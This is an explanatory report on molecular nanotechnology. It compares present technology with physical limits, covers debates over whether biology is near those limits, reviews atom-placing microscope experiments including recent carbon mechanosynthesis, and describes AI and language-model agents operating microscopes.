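The table compares technology in use around 2025 with a physical limit where a simple one exists, and otherwise with a design calculation.

| Quantity | Present technology | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength | About 8 gigapascals (the strongest commercial carbon fibre) | 50 gigapascals (Drexler's figure for diamond-like parts) | 6 |
| Energy per computing operation | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules (a 16-bit operation on an Nvidia B200 chip) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer limit for one bit at 300 K) | 150 million |
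| Storage density | About 10¹¹ bits per cubic millimetre (a 2-terabyte microSD card) | About 5 × 10¹⁷ bits per cubic millimetre (Feynman's 100 atoms per bit) | 5 million |
| Time for production equipment to double | About 23 years (a world economy growing 3 percent a year) | Under 2.8 hours (Drexler's estimate) | Over 70,000 |

The strength of a material ultimately depends on its chemical bonds. Yudkowsky and Soares give the energy of a carbon–carbon bond as about half an attojoule (0.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules). Diamond has about 1.8 × 10²⁹ atoms per cubic metre and two bonds per atom, so breaking every bond in a cubic metre would take roughly 1.8 × 10¹¹ joules. Energy per unit of volume has the same units as stress, so this figure corresponds to 180 gigapascals, the rough scale of the strongest material that carbon bonds could provide.

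By this measure the best carbon fibre is already within a factor of about 20 of the ceiling. In 2008 researchers measured a strength of about 130 gigapascals in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, but only in microscopic sheets too small to build with. Ordinary structural steel has a strength of only about half a gigapascal, so buildings and vehicles could improve far more than the best fibres could. That would take flawless material in bulk at a low price, which a nanofactory would supply if it worked.

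The essay *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* also distinguishes tensile strength from compressive strength and impact strength. A large diamond crystal is less resistant to impact than some protein-based materials, and badly joined diamond crystals could crumble like sand. A nanofactory would have to control a product's internal structure as well as its chemistry.

The computing row needs the most adjustment, although its gap looks the largest. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is the minimum heat released when a computer erases one bit. The B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on about 1,000 watts, but each operation on 16-bit numbers involves many elementary steps. If an operation takes a thousand steps, each step uses about 150,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

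The need for reliability narrows the gap further. A switch that heat flips by accident only once in 10¹⁵ operations needs an energy barrier of about 35 kT, as in the error calculation for molecular tools, which is 50 times the Landauer limit. A computer that lost this much energy as heat at every step would be only about 3,000 times more efficient than present chips. It would also use energy to move bits along wires, which the Landauer limit does not include.

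A reversible computer could go below the limit, because the limit applies to erasing information and a reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. In principle, it can recover most of its energy. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks conventional chips are already approaching their practical limits and that exotic alternatives are further away than cold fusion. Others expect reversible computing to reduce energy use by many orders of magnitude. People's views on whether computing is near its limits therefore depend on which computers they think engineers could ever build.

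In his 1959 lecture, Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of storage and calculated that all the world's books, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The If Anyone Builds It supplement compares this with a microSD card that holds 17.6 trillion bits in a storage element 0.6 millimetres per side, which works out to about 6,000 times fewer bits per unit volume. This seems to understate the gap, because the memory chips in such a card are several millimetres across. The table compares Feynman's storage density with that of the whole card, including packaging and connectors, and gives a gap of about 5 million times.

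Feynman knew that his target for storage density was achievable because DNA already stores information at about 50 atoms per bit. Cells do this without a nanofactory, although nobody can read or write DNA nearly as quickly as they can a memory card.

Of the four rows, manufacturing is the least tied to physical limits. An economy's growth depends on how much people choose to invest, and existing factories could probably double in less than 23 years if they made nothing but more factories. Drexler's figure is a design estimate, not a limit. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes under good conditions, roughly eight times faster, though a nanofactory that worked as calculated would make a much wider range of products.

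### Limits beyond ordinary matter

Molecular nanotechnology rearranges atoms without changing the atoms themselves. It could approach the limits for solid objects at ordinary temperatures and pressures, but some physical limits are much further out.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated one of these limits in 2000. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy. By E = mc², it has about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It could store around 10³¹ bits in a volume of one litre. This "ultimate laptop" would reach hundreds of millions of degrees, and Lloyd compared the inside to a thermonuclear explosion.

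Solid matter can't come close. Atoms in a solid vibrate around 10¹³ times a second. If each of the 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of carbon performed one operation per vibration, the total would be 5 × 10³⁸ operations a second, about a trillionth of Lloyd's figure. Even that is far too optimistic, because if each operation erased one bit, the kilogram would release at least 1.4 × 10¹⁸ watts of heat, about eight times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

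Energy use is another measure of how far present technology is from the physical limits. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much power they use. In the version now most common, a Type I civilisation uses about as much power as the sunlight falling on its planet, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts. A Type I civilisation would use almost 10,000 times as much, and a Type II civilisation about 20 trillion times as much.

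Nanotechnology has no fixed place on this scale. A civilisation could have a nanofactory and use hardly any energy. Self-copying machines would make it easier to build solar collectors in enormous numbers, but ordinary robots and factories might do the same more slowly.

The same is true of reaching other stars. Epoch AI describes work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who combined a 1980s design for a self-copying probe with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Completing it would take far longer. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no amount of intelligence could create a Type III civilisation within a few thousand years.

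The cosmologist John Barrow inverted Kardashev's scale in his 1998 book *Impossibility*, ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can control. His scale runs from objects about as large as people down through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. Molecular nanotechnology belongs at the level of atoms. The width of an atom is about 10¹⁰ times smaller than a metre, and the Planck length, where present theories of space break down, is about 10²⁵ times smaller again.

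Measured this way, nanotechnology covers less than a third of the distance. But Barrow's scale measures control, and control at smaller scales is useful only if the parts can form something that lasts. There may be little to build below the scale of atoms. Atoms join into stable solids of almost any shape, but nobody knows how to make stable machine parts out of nuclear matter at ordinary pressures.

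### Whether biology is already near the limits

Cells are the only working example of complex molecular machinery, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. Yudkowsky and Soares treat cells as proof that such machines are possible and as a low estimate of what machines could do. Algal cells a few thousandths of a millimetre wide use sunlight to build copies of themselves, and can double in number in less than a day. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Drexler estimates that a mechanosynthetic arm could perform a million operations a second, 5,000 times kinesin's stepping rate.

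The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that billions of years of evolution left so much room for improvement because natural selection is slow and can't plan. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent, a large advantage, takes about 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. Improvements that need several changes at once are even harder to evolve. If an organ needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five.

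The nerve that runs from a giraffe's brain to its throat travels down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and comes back up, covering about fifteen feet. The same layout gave fish a direct path to the gills, and evolution lengthened the neck without rerouting the nerve. An engineer could easily fix this on paper. Evolution has also rarely produced freely rotating wheels, because a wheel and its bearing are useless without each other. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three independent origins, all molecular.

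Their most detailed example of a possible improvement is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed in 1998. It is a hollow, one-micrometre sphere of diamond or sapphire-like material that stores oxygen under pressure. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for someone to hold their breath for about four hours.

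The central claim can be checked with the formula for the tension in the wall of a thin sphere, pr/2t, where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the wall's thickness. If the wall is a tenth as thick as the radius, the tension is five times the pressure. At 1,000 atmospheres, or about 0.1 gigapascals, the tension is 0.5 gigapascals, a hundredth of the strength Drexler gives for diamond-like material. Freitas allowed the same hundredfold safety margin.

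The calculation supports little beyond the pressure vessel. The design also needs pumps, sensors, a power supply that runs on glucose, and a mechanical computer, and it assumes that the body would tolerate the diamond surface. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might not work, but argue that another could still beat natural blood by a similar factor. This is plausible because natural cells don't store gas in high-pressure tanks.

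Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion about biology because he uses a different measure. He holds that cells are already close to the best possible nanoscale robots in any material, because they are near the thermodynamic limits for copying and arranging information. Figures for protein synthesis support him on the thermodynamic point. A cell uses roughly 80 kT of energy to add one amino acid to a protein. Choosing one amino acid out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits of information, for which the Landauer minimum is 3 kT. Protein synthesis is therefore within a factor of about 30 of the limit, far closer than any computer chip.

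Drexler's proposed nanofactory would be faster than a cell and make harder products, but by his figures it would not use much less energy per atom. It would turn about 3 megajoules into heat for each kilogram it makes, or about 14 kT per carbon atom. An amino acid contains 10 to 25 atoms, so the cell's 80 kT per amino acid works out at 3 to 8 kT per atom, not counting the energy the cell has already spent making the amino acid.

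Although a cell can be close to the physical limits when it builds proteins, the brain is far from them when it sends signals. Yudkowsky told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that each synaptic operation releases about a million times the minimum heat for erasing a bit at 300 K, and that nerve fibres carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light. A synapse does more than switch a single bit, so the heat figure overstates its inefficiency, as the figure for the Nvidia chip does, but the brain is still far from the limit.

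Yudkowsky bases his own case on the strength of materials. For many years he has contrasted diamond with proteins. Diamond has strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. He says proteins are held together by van der Waals forces ("static cling, basically"), which are weak attractions between neighbouring molecules. A physicist writing as titotal objected in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that this description of proteins is wrong.

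A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. The chain stays folded mainly because of hydrogen bonds and the tendency of its oily parts to avoid water, with some van der Waals attraction and sometimes covalent bonds between sulphur atoms. In one common folded structure, titotal counted about 90 percent covalent bonds and 10 percent hydrogen bonds. Breaking a mole of covalent bonds takes hundreds of kilojoules, compared with about 10 kilojoules for hydrogen bonds and 0.4 to 4 for van der Waals forces.

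Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the weakest links. A structure of steel beams joined with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape. One protein engineer partly agreed with him, calling the static-cling picture obviously incorrect factually but a good analogy. If covalent bonds fixed a protein-like molecule's shape, it would probably keep working over a much wider range of temperatures and in many more liquids.

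The weakest-link reply also has a problem, because the number and arrangement of bonds matter as much as their type. An organic chemist who reviewed titotal's argument gave the example of a strand pulled from a Kevlar fibre. If the strand is long enough, it snaps before it slides out, because thousands of hydrogen bonds together hold more firmly than a single covalent bond. Yudkowsky conceded that the bonds in bone are individually as strong as those in diamond, and that bone is weaker mainly because its crystals are irregular and full of faults.

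So titotal is right about what proteins contain, and Yudkowsky is right that something much harder and more heat-resistant is possible, which titotal doesn't dispute. Neither point conflicts with Cannell's, since a diamond machine could be far tougher than a cell and still need about as much energy to arrange each atom. The practical disagreement is about where to start, and titotal thinks that people who want better molecular machines soon, and any AI short of godlike ability, should modify living systems, because evolution has tested them for more than three billion years. If so, a near-human AI might produce many of the benefits people expect from nanotechnology without getting much closer to a nanofactory.

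### Why the size of the gap does not fix the time

A large gap in technology can close faster than a small one. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than seven years later, in July 1945. A kilogram of plutonium, if all of it splits, releases nearly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, and the energy they stored per kilogram roughly tripled over the next three decades.

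A calculation of the maximum energy content would not have shown which project would finish first, because that depended on the problems each had to solve. A few heavy materials can sustain a fission chain reaction, so the fission project's main tasks were to purify enough of the material and bring it together fast enough. A better battery needs electrodes and an electrolyte that work together for years without catching fire, and a process for manufacturing them.

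Feynman's lecture contains a similar example from nanotechnology. His estimate of storage density was sound, and DNA was already proof that it was achievable. More than sixty years later, after one of the largest engineering efforts in history, commercial memory is still thousands to millions of times less dense than he estimated was possible.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom says that studies of what is physically feasible in computer hardware can at best show what will happen if people want it to, but not when. He expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit in about 2007. Chips kept improving after that because engineers changed the materials and shape of the transistor, so the limit of one design was well short of the limit of physics.

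The far future can still be easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position is hard to guess after one hour but who will predictably have arrived after five. The completion conjecture predicts where technology will eventually end up. The fourth step of the marker argument needs something closer to an estimate of how fast technology will get there, which the physical limits alone don't provide.

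Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate guess that nanotechnology is mostly a problem of thinking and that the necessary experiments won't take very long, at least for a superintelligence. If they are right, faster thinking would greatly shorten the time needed to develop it. Epoch AI makes the general point that some technologies are harder to develop than others, whoever is trying. For example, a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe.

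The time a near-human AI took to develop nanotechnology would be only limited evidence about how long other technologies would take. If it built a nanofactory in three years, that would show that this route was short, and the factory would speed up work on materials and computers. But it would show little about how long it would take to build enough solar collectors to capture a star's output. If the AI took fifty years, the cause might be a problem specific to nanotechnology, such as an early tool that is unusually hard to make, while chips and medicine improved quickly.

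There may be no clear moment when nanotechnology arrives. In an essay reprinted in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, Hanson argued that people who think about the future tend to imagine machines that are too self-sufficient. Drexler's factory would need to automate everything in a single device, including quality control, waste management and error recovery. Hanson expected factories to become more precise and automated gradually, while still depending on parts and knowledge from elsewhere, without a sudden "genie nanotech revolution".

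Yudkowsky partly agreed. He found it extremely plausible that automation would increase gradually, with human operators overseeing larger and larger systems until some needed no operators at all. He also thought molecular machinery would be easier to automate than an ordinary factory, because its parts behave more regularly and no people walk around inside it. If the change is gradual, an AI could make atomically precise parts for years before any factory makes a complete copy of itself.

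## Laboratory experiments that place atoms by machine

Laboratories can already make atomically precise structures, but only small ones, and slowly. They use scanning probe microscopes, which bring a very sharp tip to within about a nanometre of a surface and scan it line by line. These experiments are the nearest thing to a test of Drexler's calculations, because the microscope does the job of his molecular arm.

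### How a microscope moves an atom

A scanning tunnelling microscope applies a small voltage between its tip and a conducting surface. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens. Nearly all the current therefore flows through the tip atom closest to the surface, which is why the microscope can show single atoms. An atomic force microscope measures force instead. Its tip sits on a vibrating sensor, whose frequency shifts when the surface attracts or repels the tip.

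In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at about 4 K. They lowered the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope over each atom until the attraction was strong enough to drag it, pulled it into place and raised the tip again. This took very little force because xenon barely bonds to anything.

Atoms in a strong solid are harder to move because each is firmly bonded to its neighbours. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pressed the tip of a force microscope onto a chosen silicon atom until it came out of the surface, and they also put a single atom into a hole made this way. They applied no voltage, so mechanical force alone broke and formed the bonds. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues repeatedly swapped the outermost atom of a tip for one in the surface to write patterns of silicon into a layer of tin. Alonso Perez, Blunt and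 colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, admire this method because each swap leaves the tip ready for the next, but they note that it depends on a lucky combination of elements and does not work easily with other materials.

Problems usually come from the tip. Microscopists often repair a bad tip by pushing it into the surface and checking whether the image improves, so they seldom know how its last few atoms are arranged. Sliding atoms sideways tends to leave the tip unchanged, but picking them up and putting them down can alter it. Most structures that people have built with these microscopes are therefore flat. One of the largest, an atomic memory that Kalff and colleagues completed in 2016, took many thousands of automated moves and held about a kilobyte.

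### The attempt on diamond

Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration informally in late 2000, aiming to build with diamond from the start. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. The effort was small, with donated time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Most of the research focused on the first step, making diamond by mechanosynthesis.

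*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part II* (2004), one of the papers from this programme, examines a tool for adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The tool consists of small diamond-like cages, with germanium atoms at the two corners that hold the carbon pair. Germanium bonds to carbon less strongly than carbon does, which should make the pair easier to release. Because the tool holds the pair by chemical bonds, the pair must first bond to the diamond, and then the tool must pull away hard enough to break its bonds to the pair.

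The energies came from density functional theory, a standard approximate method based on quantum mechanics. When the pair touches the diamond, the system releases about 3 electronvolts, over 100 times kT at room temperature, so contact should happen readily. Withdrawing the tool while leaving the pair behind takes about 5 electronvolts. A mechanical arm could supply that, but pulling harder does not control which bonds break, and pulling the pair back off the diamond takes less energy than detaching the tool from it.

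In simulations of the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later paper's more detailed simulation, the germanium tool placed the pair reliably. The later result could be right, since the outcome depends on vibrations and the order in which bonds break as well as on the total energy. But five runs are very few, and only an experiment can settle such a large disagreement between two simulations of the same tool.

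The 2004 calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if they met end to end, and that a tool that brushed against another's side would tear hydrogen atoms off that side. A single tool in a vacuum chamber avoids both problems, but a factory would have to keep millions of tools apart.

By September 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration had computed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, including the reactions for making and recharging the tools. In October 2008 Moriarty's group at Nottingham, the project's only experimental team, began experiments with $3 million of funding. Moriarty had joined the project after arguing the sceptical side in a 2004 debate with a supporter of molecular nanotechnology.

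The group gave up on diamond after ten months. Moriarty later explained that the surface was extremely hard to image, and that only one group seemed ever to have imaged it at the atomic scale. Without an image, an experimenter cannot aim the tool or see whether it left anything behind. Years of calculation about the best tool had not dealt with this problem. The project missed its timetable and placed no carbon on diamond.

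### What Moriarty's group did instead

The group switched to silicon, which is much easier to image. On the silicon surface they used, atoms form tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. At about 5 K and with no voltage, the researchers brought the tip close enough for its attraction to tilt a pair the other way, and they could also tilt it back. But in hundreds of attempts on the regular surface, they never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour. They had controlled the angle of a chemical bond mechanically, but both atoms stayed attached to the surface.

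More recently the group has placed copper atoms. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe loading the tip by pushing it into a copper surface, then pressing it down elsewhere to leave an atom behind. They once deposited five single atoms in a row, but this was an exception, and a clump often follows a single atom. Other groups have placed single atoms more consistently, over hundreds of depositions.

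One of these copper results supports the case for working in three dimensions. When the researchers slid a third atom up to a pair, the three always formed a straight line, but when they lowered it from above, the three formed a compact triangle. The structure formed can therefore depend on the path an atom takes, and sliding cannot produce every structure.

### Removing hydrogen from silicon

The most widely used atomic-scale method for silicon removes atoms. Researchers first make the silicon surface unreactive by attaching one hydrogen atom to each silicon atom on it. A microscope tip at 3 to 8 volts then knocks off chosen hydrogen atoms, leaving reactive "dangling bonds" on the silicon (*Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data*, 2025). Phosphine or arsine gas reacts only at those places, where it deposits phosphorus or arsenic atoms.

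This method has produced single-atom transistors and components for quantum computers. In January 2025, Joseph Lyding wrote in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that it was still the only fabrication tool with atomic resolution for silicon surfaces, 30 years after its invention. Its patterns survive at room temperature, unlike IBM's xenon letters.

The gas is this method's weak point. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) point out that its molecules arrive in random orientations, and that researchers have placed only a few elements with atomic precision. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that aims to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company fund it, and Freitas and Merkle are among its researchers.

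They solve the tip problem by swapping the roles of tip and sample. They scatter tall, rigid molecules over a flat silicon sample, and in place of a sharp tip they use a silicon chip whose end, after heating to 1,200 °C, is a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. As the chip passes over a molecule, the molecule's protruding end acts as the tip and images the chip. The chip is the workpiece, and each molecule is a tool whose structure chemists already know. Once a molecule has reacted, they move the chip to a fresh one, which can image the same spot and continue the work.

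Each molecule has three legs, a cage containing a germanium atom, and two carbon atoms on top, capped with an iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom. The researchers then set the voltage to zero and bring the chip closer. They calculated the energy barrier to a hydrogen atom moving from the silicon to the carbon at two distances. At the larger distance, the barrier is about 1.2 electronvolts, which is more than 3,000 times kT at 4.4 K, so heat never causes the transfer. At the shorter distance, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen transfers. This is mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense, and it worked in 27 of 28 trials.

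### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the same company reported the reverse operation. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on hydrogen-covered silicon. Each placement goes as follows:

1. A voltage removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip and leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
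2. Away from the building site, a higher voltage removes the iodine from the molecular tool.
3. The researchers line up the tool with the site, set the voltage to zero and bring the two together. They go 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt and take a new image after each one, until something changes.
4. The carbon bonds to one silicon atom. As the chip retracts, the tool's germanium–carbon bond breaks, and the carbon pair bends over to bond with the second silicon atom.
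5. A fresh molecule images the result.

They used this procedure to draw an X out of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. This is a small step toward building upwards, because the second pair bonds to the first as well as to the silicon. The structures stayed intact for days or longer at 4 K.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it was far less predictable. Sometimes it left its carbon behind, and sometimes it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. The new molecule removed a silicon atom every time.

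| Operation | Successes | Temperature | Largest structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom (Barrera and colleagues) | 27 of 28 | 4.4 K | One atom removed at a time |
| Leave carbon on bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 107 of 197 | 4 K | About 5 aimed steps |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool (Blue and colleagues) | 163 of 163 | 4 K and 77 K | About 10 atoms removed |
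| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | 184 of 197 | 4 K | 18 carbon atoms |
| Complete two four-carbon chains side by side (Cowie and colleagues) | 27 of 32 | 4 K | 8 carbon atoms |

The experiments in the second and fourth rows used the same tool. On bare silicon, the tool left carbon behind in 54 percent of attempts, in various arrangements. On prepared silicon, it produced the intended arrangement 93 percent of the time, because hydrogen covered almost everything else the carbon could have reacted with. Preparing the site was therefore at least as important as designing the tool.

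Calculations only partly predicted these results. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond. In the experiments the germanium bond nearly always broke, although from those strengths alone one would expect the silicon bond to break first and the carbon to stay on the tool. A fuller simulation of the tool and surface together matched the experiments, so the problem was less with quantum chemistry in general than with relying on a small difference between two bond energies.

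The researchers identify their products by comparing images with simulated ones, but this comparison can mislead them. Moriarty's group saw bright lines between molecules where hydrogen bonds would be expected. Other researchers then showed that a flexible molecule on the tip can produce such lines even where there is no bond. Alonso Perez and colleagues conclude that the most misleading images are often the ones that confirm what people expect.

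The evidence for the carbon pairs goes beyond a single image. The tool changes recognisably after it releases its carbon, and a different chemical route produces the same feature on bare silicon. But that route comes from the same company, and Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as intellectual property. Replication by an outside laboratory would make the case much stronger.

### How far this is from an assembler

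Laboratories have still reached only one of the five endpoints, controlled placement. The carbon results extend it from loosely held xenon to strong bonds. The inverted microscope is programmable in a loose sense, because it can follow different instructions to make different patterns. But it is laboratory equipment, and nothing it has built could position anything.

The 7 percent failure rate is several million times higher than Drexler's designs allow, since a minimal assembler could tolerate a rate of only one in 100 million. At 93 percent per step, a sequence of 100 placements would finish without a mistake about once in a thousand tries. The tool removed silicon atoms 163 times in a row without failing, but that record is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 percent, so it doesn't show that the tool is reliable enough.

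Correcting mistakes would help a lot. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. Two other groups have used a tip to put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon, which Moriarty's group had tried and failed to do. A microscope that checks every step can tolerate a much higher error rate than a sealed factory that cannot inspect its work, but the checking takes time.

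Cowie and colleagues report success rates but not the number of placements per hour. Their procedure is slow because it includes several scans for each placement. Even at one minute per placement, building an assembler of 20 million atoms, two atoms at a time, would take 19 years of continuous work. Drexler's arm, at a million placements a second, would make the same number of placements in about ten seconds.

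Using many chips at once would shorten the 19 years, though each would need its own positioning system. The supply of tools is also a constraint, because each molecular tool places one carbon pair and is then used up. The researchers then move to another tool that chemists made in a flask, but a nanofactory would have to recharge its tools or make new ones. All this work also takes place on silicon. A machine that builds with diamond would need a surface that experimenters can image, or a way to work without seeing it.

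### AI at the controls

Computers were assembling structures atom by atom before modern AI. More than a decade ago, Joseph Stroscio, Robert Celotta and colleagues had a microscope that built perfect small patterns by itself, and the kilobyte memory also relied on ordinary automation. Machine learning has mainly improved the choice of each move.

*Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a program that learned by trial and error to drag silver atoms across a silver surface. For each move it chose the voltage, the conductance (which sets how close the tip is) and where the tip should start and stop. Silver atoms can rest in two kinds of hollow on this surface. The program put atoms in the hollow nearest the target about 93 percent of the time counting only one kind, and about 61 percent counting both kinds, which lie closer together. It then built a 42-atom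 lattice without human help.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory extended this approach to molecules. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), one program finds the molecules in an image, another chooses how to move them, and a third plans routes, which helps when a molecule seems stuck. Together, the programs built a lattice that imitates graphene. The silver and Oak Ridge systems both slide atoms or molecules across a surface, which is easier than moving an atom from one strong bond to another.

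Moriarty's group is now training a similar program on caesium atoms and giving it measurements of force as well as current. Alonso Perez and colleagues ask whether AI could choose the right tip for each reaction, correct errors, and so bring microscopes closer to the nanofactory that Drexler proposed. They don't predict that it will, and they say the system must recognise what it is looking at and decide what to do next, as well as move atoms well.

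Language models have begun to take on that second part. Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, gave a system one broad question about how a material's electrical polarisation switches. A language model chose which measurements to take and when to stop, while fixed algorithms calculated exact positions and ran the instrument. They divided the work this way because, over repeated runs, the model usually proposed the same physical quantities to map but calculated the maps differently. The system took measurements but did not move atoms.

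Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, had language models prepare the microscope's tip but not place atoms. Preparing a tip can take an expert hours, and the same action can help or harm. In one run, a voltage pulse spoiled the tip and an identical second pulse sharpened it. A human expert first taught the system the techniques. It then worked alone on tips in poor condition and produced usable ones in 71 minutes with one leading model and 116 minutes with another. A smaller model failed. The researchers did not compare the system directly with a person, so we know from these times that it can do the job but not how much faster it is.

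The failures are more informative about what a near-human AI would need. When the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, the model guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and ordered longer and longer moves. An operator then told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, but 6,000 steps still moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. In another test an operator secretly bent the tip. The model noticed that something was wrong and eventually stopped, but never worked out the cause. The operator then took over and couldn't get a proper image either, so this case shows less about the model's judgement than the jammed motor does.

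Better reasoning might have diagnosed the jam, but some problems need equipment that the AI can control. CBN's researchers have already automated one such task: a program heats the silicon chip, monitors the pressure in the vacuum chamber and pauses when the pressure rises too far. In the Boston College laboratory where Cheng and colleagues work, the model had no way to turn the sample. During one run, it searched for a clean surface for 222 minutes without finding one, then recommended replacing the tip, although the tip may have been fine. A person rotated the sample holder by 120 degrees to expose a fresh area, and the model finished the job in 29 minutes.

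## Laboratory work with proteins and DNA as a first step

Biochemists work with molecules that fold into exact shapes by themselves in water, trillions at once, while scanning probe microscopes place a few atoms at a time. Drexler's 1981 proposal relied on such folding molecules, and AI has changed biochemistry far more than it has changed microscopy.

### The staged route

Proteins work in water and building diamond needs a vacuum, so the plan is for each generation of tools to build a stiffer one:

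1. Designed proteins or DNA structures fold and join together in water.
2. Simple machines built from them bring other molecules together to make something stiffer than protein, such as a mineral or a densely cross-linked polymer.
3. Machines of this stiffer material hold their tools more steadily, so they can use more reactive molecules and depend less on water.
4. After several such generations, sealed dry machines build diamond-like parts.

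One step would not be enough, because an arm accurate to 0.02 nanometres has to be about 2,500 times stiffer than an early biological device. Drexler expects such a device to be accurate to a nanometre, which corresponds to a stiffness of about 0.004 newtons per metre by the formula for thermal shaking.

An early machine can place its building blocks imprecisely if they are large and fit together in only one way. The machine brings a block to within a nanometre or so of its place, and the attraction between matching surfaces pulls it the rest of the way. This doesn't work for a pair of bare carbon atoms, which bond to almost anything nearby.

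### What the ribosome proves

The ribosome makes a different protein from each genetic message, which proves that programmed molecular assembly is possible. A bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids a second. Its proteins contain about 7,500 amino acids in total, so it could make the protein for another ribosome in a little over six minutes. But well over half of a ribosome's weight is RNA, which other machinery in the cell has to make, along with the fuel and amino acids the ribosome uses.

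General, high-performance assembly is a much stronger claim. A ribosome makes a chain that folds by itself, rather than putting atoms at chosen points in space, so a designer who wants a particular shape must find a chain that folds into it. Ribosomes also insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand. At one mistake in 3,000, about a tenth of proteins 300 amino acids long would contain an error. Drexler's proposed arm would work about 50,000 times faster than a ribosome, and his mature systems would make hundreds of billions of times fewer mistakes.

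Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that ribosomes can still lead to much more general machines, because proteins can move molecules other than amino acids and make them react, which is how cells make bone and wood. They think it almost certain that some genome could produce a tiny arm that manipulates individual atoms. They say evolution would be unlikely to produce one, for the same reason that it has rarely produced the wheel.

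This explains why the absence of such arms in nature is weak evidence against them, but it doesn't show that they would work. In bone, proteins control where a hard mineral grows, but the mineral still grows as crystals do, from dissolved ions that arrive at random, and the proteins don't put each atom in place.

Biochemists have already extended what ribosomes can make. *Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a survey by dozens of specialists, describes cells that build amino acids unknown in nature into their proteins. Some of the resulting enzymes work by mechanisms not known in nature. Chemists can also make proteins without ribosomes, by joining shorter chains of amino acids. The largest protein made this way is a mirror image of a natural enzyme and has 883 amino acids in three separately made pieces. These methods widen the choice of first tools, but the products are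 still chains that fold in water.

### From a 1981 proposal to routine design

When Drexler proposed this route, protein engineering barely existed. Ai and colleagues recall that some contemporaries called it a "pipe-dream". People could reasonably think then that designers would first have to solve the folding problem, by calculating all the forces on a protein chain and the path it takes as it folds, and that they might never manage it.

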